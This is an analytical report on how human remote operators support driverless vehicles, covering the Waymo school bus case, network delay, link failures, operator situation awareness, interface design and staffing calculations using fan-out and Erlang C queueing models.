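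The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the bus had its signals on before the agent was asked and still had its stop arms out after the agent answered. A poor or frozen picture is more plausible, since it could have shown a flashing light while it was dark, but the Board has not published what the agent saw.

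The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A centre could ask the two separately, offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and require a second opinion before sending any answer that would let a car stopped near a bus proceed. These measures would add a few seconds, which hardly matters when the car is already stopped.

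Waymo's trouble with school buses goes beyond one agent's mistake. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could make them slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. In November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished updating the software. Waymo responds that police have not cited its cars for this since March. A recall query is not a finding of a defect, and the Board has described an agent's answer in only one of these cases, the one on 12 January.

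### Where the delay comes from

An operator always sees events after a delay. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can record an event up to 33 milliseconds late. The vehicle then compresses the video, because raw camera data would overload a mobile network. The network carries it to the centre, where a computer decodes it and a screen displays it. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can add another 17 milliseconds. The operator then has to notice the event, decide what to do and press something. The centre's computer encodes the command and sends it back, and the vehicle decodes it and acts.

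Stronger compression saves time on a weak network but loses detail that the operator may need. Nuro, another developer of driverless vehicles, says its link adapts to network conditions and keeps the total delay to a few hundred milliseconds.

Markey's office asked the companies for average and worst-case figures. The table gives one-way delays in milliseconds, from the companies' letters and later correspondence.

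| Company | Average or typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 (median) | not reported |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 (median) | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported |
| Motional | 300 to the centre, 80 to the car | not reported |
| Zoox | not reported | 333 |
| Aurora | not reported | not reported |
| Tesla | not reported | not reported |

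Motional's figures probably differ so much by direction because video contains far more data than a command. Its full loop takes about 380 milliseconds, not counting the operator's time. The companies may not all have measured the same steps, so small differences between their figures mean little. Tesla's missing figures are the most important gap, because Tesla is the company whose remote staff drive the vehicles.

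The senator's office and Waymo disagree about whether distance affects the delay. Waymo says its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replies that Waymo's overseas figure is two-thirds higher than its American one. Both can be right, because a signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds about 8 milliseconds, which is small compared with the delay from other steps, but crossing the Pacific to the Philippines adds at least 55. That is perhaps half of the extra 100 milliseconds Waymo reports, and the network route presumably accounts for the rest.

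### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels 3.4 metres at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The remote driver also needs time to react, and the car needs room to brake. The table assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds for the whole loop, a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s | Distance in 1.3 s, with reaction | Braking distance | Total |
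|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 5.8 m | 2.0 m | 7.8 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 14.5 m | 12.5 m | 27.0 m |

Tesla's cap of 10 mph therefore cuts the total stopping distance to less than a third of that at an ordinary city speed. Most of the reduction comes from shorter reaction and braking distances, which would be much the same for a driver in the car. The link accounts for only 1.3 of the 7.8 metres.

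Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who turns the wheel sees the result only after the command has reached the car and a new picture has come back. If the car seems not to respond, the driver is likely to turn the wheel further, and by the time the picture shows the first turn, the car has turned too much. The driver can avoid this by making a small correction and waiting to see its effect, but that is practical only at low speed.

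The senator's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Neumeier and others, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*, as suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If that delay is for the full loop, several companies' one-way figures would reach or exceed it once the return trip is added.

How much network delay affects advice to a stopped car depends on how long the advice stays true. A closed left lane will probably still be closed in an hour, so a half-second delay only makes the car wait slightly longer, but a report that no pedestrian is about to cross may be false before it arrives. The software therefore has to keep checking anything that changes quickly, and the operator should answer questions about things that don't. A school bus is hard to classify because its signals may stay on for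 a minute and then change within a second.

Since Waymo's agents take seconds to answer, cutting the network delay from 250 to 150 milliseconds would make hardly any difference to their advice. Markey's office treats the differences between the companies' figures as a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The case for a published limit on delay is stronger for remote driving.

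### Weak and broken links

A connection can also fail altogether. All the companies that discussed this with Senator Markey said that the vehicle would then respond without remote help. Motional's cars make a controlled stop or remain safely stopped. Nuro's come to "a safe state". Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and its agents are instructed to escalate if the delay becomes too long. Markey's office takes such responses as proof that the vehicles depend on the centre. The service does depend on it, because it stops when the link fails, but it doesn't follow that a car needs the link to stop safely.

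Nuro also has several backups for its connection, and Zoox uses a private wireless network that only its own devices can join. Backup links help most if they fail for different reasons. If two links are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. If they share a mast or a power supply, both may be down close to 1% of the time. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vehicle maker cannot guarantee a connection even with redundant equipment, because it doesn't control the masts or how many other people use them. A citywide outage is a separate problem because it cuts off hundreds of vehicles at once.

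Engineers have proposed ways to make remote driving less dangerous when the connection is weak. Neumeier and Facchi, whose work Brettin and colleagues review, would plan routes only along roads with a good enough network and lower the speed when it gets worse. Other researchers would have the remote driver keep a corridor ahead of the vehicle free of obstacles, so the vehicle always has room to brake if the video cuts out. Hans and Walter say that depending on good coverage would likely limit remote driving to separate patches of road, which they call "ODD-Islands". Remote assistance can cover the gaps between these patches better than remote driving can.

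### Protection against false commands

An intruder who could send commands to a fleet might do more harm than any network fault. Companies therefore encrypt the link, so that outsiders cannot read or alter messages, and authenticate both ends. May Mobility, for instance, requires digital certificates for connections to its vehicles. Its system also blocks expired commands, which is useful even without an attacker, because a genuine approval to cross a junction may be dangerous if it arrives ten seconds late.

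Staff accounts need protection too. Tesla and Waymo require operators to log in with a physical security device as well as their usual credentials. A Waymo agent's account can use only the tools the agent is certified for, and agents cannot change their own certification. Tesla's software assigns each operator a car instead of letting them choose one, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee, or someone with a stolen login, to pick a target.

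Aurora's strongest protection is that its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder in the assistance system could not use it to drive one. The intruder might still send false advice, and the truck's own checks would then be the last defence. The Austin case suggests how those checks could fail. An authorised person sent the "No" over a working link, so encryption and passwords would not have stopped it.

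### A separate operational design domain for remote driving

Companies often present remote operation as a way to get a vehicle through places its software cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues see a serious flaw in this, because the plan relies on that same software as the backup if the connection fails. For example, if the connection drops while a remote driver is taking a car through roadworks outside its operational design domain, the driver can no longer steer, and the software was not designed to work there. Nobody can be sure how the car will behave. It could hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

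Simply braking when the connection drops is not reliably safe. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. A rear-end collision was highly likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would, and the researchers judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions.

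Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that remote operation should have its own operational design domain, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, without the link. An operator could drive or advise the vehicle within this domain but should not take it outside, however good the network is. A dedicated on-board system would perform the manoeuvre. Because this system would only have to bring the vehicle to a suitable stop, not complete the trip, its domain could be larger than that of the main driving software.

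In their example, the main software can drive on a motorway at up to 80 km/h in dry weather. The remote driving system and its stopping function also work in rain, but neither system works in snow. An authority might allow the vehicle on that road in summer, because a remote driver could take over if it rained, and the vehicle could still stop properly if the connection then failed. In winter the authority might refuse permission, because snow could leave the vehicle with no system designed to stop it.

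The rule would cover remote assistance as well as remote driving. Shi and colleagues require an assistant to keep watching when advice takes a vehicle outside its domain, but the assistant can't see new hazards once the video freezes. Brettin and colleagues allow for possible exceptions in emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, where leaving the vehicle behind could do more harm than an unpredictable stop.

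By this test, Tesla's speed cap helps but is not enough. A car at 10 mph can stop in about two metres, so a car that loses its link in a quiet side street will probably be fine. On a level crossing, though, a car that stops that quickly may be left on the tracks. Waymo's 2 mph tool has a similar weakness, since a car that loses its connection halfway to the shoulder may be left partly in the fast lane. It would still be no worse off than before the agent tried to move it.

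The proposal is a design argument that nobody has yet tested on a road. One author works for Vay, although the rule would work against the company's interest by making remote driving harder to offer. The main objection is cost, because a company that chose remote driving to avoid building a driverless car would have to build a good part of one anyway. Brettin and colleagues concede that a system able to stop safely in difficult conditions, with no driver to fall back on, already counts as Level 4 automation, the same level as a driverless taxi.

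## Can a person understand an unfamiliar scene quickly enough?

Even over a perfect connection, an operator who opens a help request has to work out what is happening around the car. A moment earlier, the operator may have been helping a different car in another city. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that research on ordinary drivers does not cover this problem, because a remote operator has to understand a scene without being in it.

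A driver who looks up from a phone in a partly automated car faces a milder version of the remote operator's problem. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the road. People often take the wheel sooner than that. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such experiments, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review published by the British government, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds. These figures are only a loose guide to remote work, because the drivers could feel the car move and had usually seen the street a minute before.

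### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher Mica Endsley, who developed the idea with military pilots, called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection.

The Austin school bus case illustrates each level. The agent first had to see the flashing red lights and the extended stop arms. Comprehension meant recognising that the bus was picking up pupils and that the car therefore had to wait. Projection meant expecting that a child might step into the road. The agent may have answered "No" because they missed the signals or misread the scene. According to the NTSB, four other vehicles passed the bus between the car's stop and the agent's answer, and an agent who saw them may have concluded that the signals were off. The car's question covered only what was there and what it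 meant. An agent who also considered what could happen next would have had a reason to hold the car when in doubt, because releasing it wrongly could injure a child, while a needless wait would take only a minute.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues concluded in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that people probably build the levels in parallel rather than in order. In their study, ten drivers watched eight driving videos and described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The levels are still a useful checklist for investigating a wrong answer, because an operator who missed a light needs a better picture, while one who misunderstood it needs better training.

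### How long a decision takes

The experiment closest to the task of responding to a stopped car is in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London. Mutzenich recruited 52 ordinary British drivers, not trained operators, and got usable data from 47. They watched 360-degree footage filmed from the roof of a stationary car, showing obstacles such as cones, closed gates and dead ends. For each scene, they chose whether the car should continue, go left, go right or reverse. Each person saw 30 scenes on a monitor, turning the view with a mouse, and 30 in a virtual-reality headset.

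On the monitor, participants took 5.81 seconds on average and chose correctly 92% of the time. With the headset, they took 4.65 seconds and chose correctly 96% of the time. Reported workload did not differ significantly, but many participants found the headset extremely uncomfortable, which would matter more over a shift than in a session of under an hour. On the monitor, deciding to reverse took about 50% longer than deciding to continue, presumably because people ruled out the other directions first.

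Six seconds is quick enough for most stopped cars but far too slow to prevent a collision. The figure also excludes the time needed to open the request and watch the car act on the answer, which staffing calculations include in handling time.

The error rate is more worrying than the delay. Volunteers using the monitor got about one answer in twelve wrong, even though the researchers had removed 22 videos because the right answer was contentious. Real requests probably include more such scenes. Trained staff who know the local rules should do better, and the car's software would block some of the wrong answers. Even so, a centre that handles thousands of requests a day cannot assume that a person's answer is correct just because the scene looks simple.

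Mutzenich also tested how much people take in from moving scenes. In an online experiment, 94 drivers watched 16 real driving videos and typed answers to three questions after each one. They got about half right. Counting only confident answers lowered the scores by more than 25%. This suggests that people watching a street on a screen miss a good deal of it. The scores can't be used as an error rate for a centre, though, because the participants answered from memory and an operator can look again.

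Adding a rear-view picture made the scores slightly worse, so another camera feed doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Mutzenich suggests that the picture distracted people, though it also covered a corner of the front view.

### Several requests at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested what happens when several cars request help at once. Their 23 participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote control. In a simulator, they had two minutes to guide one to four cars through motorway roadworks. They used three methods: choosing one of up to three paths that the car proposed, clicking waypoints, or drawing a line with the mouse. With all three methods, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

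| Method | Fewest inputs per car at the initial zoom | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a proposed path | 3 | 6.1 | 82.5 |
| Clicking waypoints | 7 | 8.0 | 65.2 |
| Drawing a line | 10 | 9.7 | 58.5 |

When people chose a path, the cars also stayed closest to the middle of their lanes and waited the least. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. People missed more requests as the number grew, and missed the most when they had to draw lines for four cars.

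Part of the advantage comes from three clicks taking less time than ten mouse strokes. The experiment also did not test deliberately bad path proposals, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed one. Still, it is good evidence that an operator should not have to draw a route when the car can offer a usable one.

### Watching a small fleet

Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied a different job, continuous watching, in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* At Coventry University, 24 people played the part of a remote monitor. In 15-minute sessions, they watched three, five, seven or nine simulated cars drive around Coventry. They had to spot any car that was stuck and pass it to an imaginary colleague. The screen showed each car's forward view, a timer for how long it had been still and a short message explaining why it had stopped. A coloured border turned amber after a car had been still for ten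 seconds.

The car's message had the strongest effect on whether participants intervened. They did so 92% of the time when a car asked for help and 6% of the time when it did not. They were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved passengers getting in or out, which the forward camera could not show.

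People intervened more often when the amber border failed to appear, both when a car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more stuck cars without it. The researchers think the border reassured participants that the car had detected its situation. That reassurance is useful during a slow passenger pick-up but could be harmful if the car is stuck. Events without the border always came last for the car concerned, so this order may also have affected the results.

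*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the main account of the same experiment, reports that situation awareness was best with five cars and that monitoring worked best with five to seven. Participants could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that needed no help. These numbers apply only to monitoring, because participants never had to solve a car's problem themselves.

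### What quiet, switching, missing senses and habit do to judgement

A long quiet watch probably makes an operator worse at noticing trouble, but the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of work. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like display for rare signals, to simulate radar duty. They missed more signals after about half an hour. The Coventry sessions lasted half that time, and each car produced a situation designed to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, so the sessions provide little evidence about a quiet shift at 3 a.m. Operations centres therefore have to base shift lengths and breaks partly on findings from radar, aviation and process control.

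There is some direct evidence on switching between tasks. Newcastle University (2024) reports that distraction and multitasking made remote drivers respond significantly later and impaired their decisions. Colley and colleagues found that people left cars waiting longer as simultaneous requests increased. Neither result isolates the effect of finishing with one car and opening a request from another, which an agent in a common pool does all day. An operator might plausibly carry over an assumption about which way a street runs, for instance, but these experiments did not measure that risk.

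Remote operators also lack information that a driver gets without trying. Linkov and Vanžura (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that drivers normally feel the slope of the road and the speed of the car through their bodies. They recommend asking remote drivers about both when testing their awareness. The loss matters less when an operator is advising a stopped car than when steering one off a grassy slope.

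The evidence on sound is weaker. Mutzenich's online participants did no better with road noise than without it. However, none of the questions depended on hearing anything, and the microphone on the bonnet picked up a lot of wind. Scores were higher with sound in the one video that contained a car horn, though a single video is only anecdotal evidence. A siren behind the car or a shout from beside it could change the right answer, so it would be unwise to remove sound based on this study.

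Habitual approval is the hardest of these problems to detect from outside, because a careful "yes" and a careless one look the same in a log. In flight-simulator experiments, people, including professional pilots, sometimes followed a wrong automated warning even when other instruments contradicted it. The closest evidence for remote operators is how strongly the Coventry participants followed the cars' messages. But following them was usually right, so the figures can't be used to tell how much of that reliance was excessive. The Austin answer was not a case of habitual approval, because the car had raised the possibility of a school bus and the agent rejected it.

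A centre could measure the problem by occasionally sending staff a recorded request that contains a bad proposal and involves no real car. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The share of bad proposals that staff approve would be a better measure of their judgement than how quickly they answer.

### Continuous watching or answering on request

The main argument for continuous watching is that a person can notice trouble the machine has missed and so never reported. A watcher also knows how the car got into its situation. The drawbacks are that continuous watching strains attention, tempts people to interfere and requires paying them to watch cars that are mostly fine.

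Operators who respond when a machine requests help can concentrate on one problem at a time and rest or do other work between calls. The robot-arm experiment by Hoque and colleagues suggests that this need not reduce the number of tasks completed. But the operator starts without context and depends on the machine to call at the right moment.

The Coventry arrangement combines the two, with one person watching and another solving the problem. The second person still faces a cold start, because they have to learn what the first one saw. A short spoken handover or a marked section of video would help, but Bogg and Birrell's experiment did not test this step, because its participants had no real person to hand the cars to.

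For a large taxi fleet, it seems better for operators normally to respond to requests for help than to watch the cars continuously. Mutzenich's participants usually understood a stationary scene within seconds, and a person watching five cars cannot give each one full attention. Continuous watching is worthwhile when the software is least reliable, for example after a collision. A centre can then assign one person to one car for a few minutes, rather than have someone watch a wall of screens all night.

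### What the operator's screen should show

An operator who starts without context should be able to replay the last seconds before the request. Waymo's agents can already rewind video. Mutzenich's stopped-car scenes did not include the car's approach to the obstacle, so they don't show whether a replay would have prevented errors. Watching ten seconds of video at double speed would also add five seconds to a decision that takes about six. The replay should therefore be optional and immediately available next to the live picture. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) propose, but have not tested, a related tool that gives people who regain contact with a system after an outage a log of what it did in their absence.

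The operator also needs to be able to see in all directions without searching for the right view. Mutzenich cites early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators first looked around with the cameras, which added a fixed 18 seconds before the vehicle could drive on. Given the result with the rear-view picture, the best arrangement is probably a large main view, with the other cameras' pictures one click away and placed so that they don't cover it.

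Displaying the reason for a machine's help request has the best experimental support, because messages strongly guided people's decisions in the Coventry study. The reason can mislead if the software has misread the scene, so the screen should also mark the relevant object and let the operator judge it. For example, "Stopped: possible school bus, lights unclear" tells the operator what to check. The screen should show few messages, because participants in the Coventry study found clear and timely information helpful but too many messages distracting, according to TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*.

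Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should send a confirming message when all is well and no message when it is unsure, because people were more likely to step in when the alert was missing. That seems risky as a general rule. Their participants had learned to expect the alert and were watching for it, but an operator with many cars may not notice a missing message. An explicit request worked 92% of the time, so it is the safer choice whenever the software can send one.

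Next, the screen should show the machine's planned action, drawn on the picture of the road. Colley and colleagues' results support this, at least when the plans are good. To discourage operators from approving plans without thinking, the screen could make refusing as prominent as approving and show what the plan assumes, such as "oncoming lane clear". The plan should also include how the intervention ends. In an earlier truck study that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitoring ten automated trucks were unsure when a truck could take over again. An expert quoted in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) stressed that a car must alert a remote driver when self-driving is available again.

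A frozen picture of an empty crossing looks just like a live one, so an operator can easily forget to consider the image's age. Showing a clock in the corner is easy but not enough, because few people will compare it with the time on the wall. When the picture is too old for the decision, it should visibly change, perhaps by turning grey, and the software should block any approval based on it. Colley and colleagues left network delay out of their simulator, so their results don't show how well such a warning would work. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on delay, describes its participants' performance as "good enough" but calls for studies of remote operation in real conditions.

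Finally, the operator needs a safe way to say they are unsure. In Mutzenich's online experiment, many correct answers came from people who were not confident in them, which a simple "yes" or "no" would not have shown. The "cannot tell" answer suggested for school buses would be useful for other requests too. If nobody answers, the software should treat the request as unapproved.

Waiting isn't safe everywhere, however. Tandon and colleagues list an incident in which a food-delivery robot blocked a fire engine. The screen should therefore also show whether the stopped machine is in anyone's way, such as on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. In those places, an unsure operator has to call a colleague immediately, and the colleague should see what the operator is unsure about along with the video.

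## How many operators does a centre need?

An unsure operator can call a colleague only if one is free, which depends on how many people are on shift. Companies publish little about their staffing levels. The best public figure is in Waymo's February 2026 post, which gives about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Neither Waymo nor its competitors seem to have published a newer count of people on duty.

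The news site Futurism divided the number of vehicles by the number of agents and got about 41 vehicles per agent (it is closer to 43). This ratio is a poor measure of workload because some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, being cleaned or parked at a depot. Waymo does not publish the number on the road, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, covering four million miles a week takes nearly 1,600 moving cars on average over day and night, or about 23 per agent.

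The 70 agents also do different jobs. About half of them work in the Philippines and cannot handle cases for the Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software assigns each request only to an agent certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people are available for any one problem.

Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistance agents are too few to steer its whole fleet of 1,600 cars, but their number doesn't show how often they help. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* nonetheless treats it as hard evidence that the software handles the vast majority of driving alone. If all 70 were busy every second of the week, they would put in 11,760 hours, or about 106 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The actual time per ride could be anywhere below that, since the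 company may keep many agents free for bad days. Only the rate of help requests would settle the question, and Waymo has not disclosed it.

The ratio is also out of date. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, nearly as many as the whole company gave in February. Almost half the miles carried no passenger, and an empty car can get stuck too, so rides are an imperfect guide to workload. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by then but kept its exact fleet sizes private. Scaling up the 70 with the fleet would probably overstate today's staff, because Waymo told Markey that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

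### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers have a measure for this, called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed it in 2003. It uses two times: the neglect time, NT, for which a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, IT, for which a person has to attend to it. While one robot runs unaided, the person can serve others, so:

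fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a taxi runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 60. Halving the length of each intervention roughly doubles fan-out, and so does doubling the time the car runs between calls.

It is too optimistic as a staffing rule. It assumes that all the robots are alike, that the operator can switch between them without losing time, and that they need help one after another. In practice, several robots sometimes need help at the same time, and all but one have to wait.

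Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people supervising several drones, later added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The correction includes the time a drone spends in a queue and the time it loses because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. If the taxi waits an average of 20 seconds, its fan-out falls from 60 to about 45. Lowering the estimate is right, but the correction requires knowing the waiting time, which itself depends on how many robots each person has.

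The extra staffing needed when operators switch tasks is also hard to estimate. Colley and colleagues cite Hashimoto and others, who ask how many extra operators are needed when one person supervising *N* vehicles has to take over one of them. The answer could be as many as *N* − 1. A shared pool of operators reduces this problem because no vehicle depends on a particular person, but the centre then has to work out how large the pool should be.

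### Offered load and waiting

Offered load, the average number of operators kept busy, is the rate of help requests multiplied by the average handling time. Handling time runs from when an operator opens a request until they are free for the next one, so it includes understanding the scene and, if necessary, watching the car act on the answer.

Suppose 1,500 active vehicles each make one request an hour, and each request takes one minute of an operator's time. These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. The centre receives 25 requests a minute, so the offered load is 25. Dividing 1,500 vehicles by the original fan-out of 60 gives the same number.

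But 25 operators would not be enough. Requests arrive unevenly, so some operators have nothing to do in a quiet minute, and they cannot save that time for a busy one. With exactly 25 operators, the centre has no spare capacity to clear a backlog, so the queue never settles at a stable length and, on average, keeps growing as long as the centre runs.

In the early twentieth century, the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how much spare capacity telephone exchanges needed. Call centres still use a version of his work, the Erlang C formula. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the formula can also be used to estimate how many remote operators a fleet needs, and that a researcher named Goodall has applied it to all driving in the United States.

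Let *a* be the offered load, *c* the number of operators and *h* the average handling time. The chance of having exactly *k* requests in the centre is proportional to *a*ᵏ/*k*! as long as there are enough operators to handle them all at once. Once all *c* operators are busy, each extra request in the queue is less likely than the one before by a factor of *a*/*c*. Adding up the cases in which everyone is busy, and dividing by the total for all cases, gives the chance that a new request has to wait:

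busy = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

free = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

chance of waiting = busy / (free + busy)

mean wait over all requests = chance of waiting × *h* / (*c* − *a*)

The table applies this to the example.

| Operators | Average share busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | no stable level | no stable level | no stable level |
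| 26 | 96% | 78% | 47 s | 29% |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 9 s | 2.3% |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 3 s | 0.2% |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.2 s | almost none |

The first few spare operators shorten waits the most. Going from 26 operators to 30 cuts the mean wait from 47 seconds to 3, while the next five save less than 3 seconds more. Thirty looks like a sensible number for an ordinary hour, but a quarter of requests still have to wait, for 12 seconds on average, and two or three an hour wait more than a minute. A wait that long is tolerable for a car in a parking bay but could be serious for one on a level crossing, so the centre should answer urgent requests first.

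Thirty operators also leave less room for error than it appears from the table. If requests rise by a fifth, perhaps because engineers have made the cars' detectors more sensitive, the load reaches 30 and the queue again has no stable level. The same happens if the average request takes 72 seconds instead of 60. A planner who has measured the load on a few good days should test the staffing plan against a higher load.

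Erlang C assumes that every request stays in the queue until somebody answers it. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent does, so the formula would overstate their waits if it counted every request in full. A centre like Waymo's should count the time agents spend on requests, including those the car withdraws before the agent finishes.

The formula also assumes that any operator can take any request. If the centre split its 30 operators into two groups of 15, each serving half the cars, 40% of requests would wait instead of 25%, and the mean wait would rise from 3 seconds to nearly 10. One group could have a queue while operators in the other sat idle. This favours serving several cities from one pool of operators and training staff to handle several kinds of request, although collisions and other difficult cases may still need specialists.

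Larger fleets need fewer operators per vehicle for the same reason. The next table is still based on one 60-second request per vehicle-hour, with a target mean wait of about 3 seconds.

| Active vehicles | Offered load | Operators needed | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 300 | 5 | 8 | 38 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 15,000 | 250 | about 260 | 58 |

The software is equally good in every row. A start-up with 20 cars per operator may therefore have cars as capable as those of a large competitor with 50 per operator.

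### From posts to people

These figures are for posts, each of which takes several employees to fill around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each post needs 4.2 people before allowing for absences. If holidays, sickness and training take up eight weeks of each employee's year, the number rises to about five.

The exact figure depends on the roster and the breaks. The companies' letters to Markey give enough detail to compare three of them. The table assumes the same eight weeks of absence for each, and five shifts a week at Tesla and May Mobility.

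| Company | Pattern | Hours per person per week | People per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, alternating four and three a week | 42, including breaks | 4.7 |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work per shift | 37.5 | 5.3 |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work per shift | 34.6 | 5.7 |

Aurora's figure looks lowest partly because its letter does not give the length of breaks, so the table counts them as working time. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Its published shifts run only from 7.45 a.m. to 6 p.m., so its row shows how many operators the same pattern would require if the company stayed open all night. May Mobility's frequent breaks add nearly one person per post compared with a plain 40-hour week, but attention would probably suffer without them.

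Shift handovers also take staff time. Waymo gives 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as typical shifts. Each nine-hour shift overlaps the next by an hour, so covering one position for 24 hours takes 27 hours of staff time. The overlap lets staff pass on unfinished problems, and a centre can also schedule it for a busy time of day.

Waymo's letter gives the number of agents on duty, 70, but not the total workforce. At five people per post, the total would be about 350, and the patterns in the table give a range of roughly 330 to 400. These estimates assume that the number on duty stays constant through nights and weekends.

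A centre can leave some posts empty when demand is low. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day and sets its staffing accordingly. If the example fleet has 1,500 cars out for 16 hours a day and 300 for the other eight hours, the centre needs 30 operators during the busy hours and eight at night. That takes about 113 employees, compared with about 150 to fill 30 posts around the clock. Cutting the night shift in proportion to the fleet would leave six operators and raise the mean wait to more than half a minute, because a small group copes less well with uneven arrivals.

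### Why remote driving takes more people

The examples so far assume remote assistance, with each request taking one minute of an operator's time. A remote driver is busy the whole time they are driving the vehicle. If every truck in a fleet needs a remote driver for half the day, the offered load is half an operator per truck, 30 times that of a taxi that needs one minute of help an hour.

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) compares freight trucks driven from the cab with trucks driven remotely. The baseline has 250 drivers, one per truck. In one remote-driving scenario, 125 teleoperators serve the same 250 trucks. This can work because a teleoperator can switch to another truck when one is standing still between trips, while a driver in the cab has to wait with the vehicle.

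The study measures service by how long trucks wait for a teleoperator. A company decides what average wait it can accept, then finds the smallest staff that achieves it. The study also found that fewer teleoperators were needed when the system ran for more hours of the day, presumably because trips could be spread out instead of competing for the same teleoperators. This reduction depends on customers accepting deliveries at other times, and freight is easier to reschedule than people's trips to work.

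Halving the number of drivers would be a large saving, but a modest one compared with having one operator for every 50 taxis. A company that drives its vehicles remotely for whole trips still needs a workforce that grows almost in proportion to its traffic. One that drives them remotely only for rare rescues, as Tesla says it does, has much the same staffing problem as a company that only gives advice, except that each rescue may take several minutes.

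### When requests come in groups

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, which is its least realistic assumption for a fleet in one city. A broken traffic light or a crowd leaving a stadium can cause many cars to request help for the same reason within minutes. The centre needs far more operators during those minutes, even though the average number of requests over the day may hardly change.

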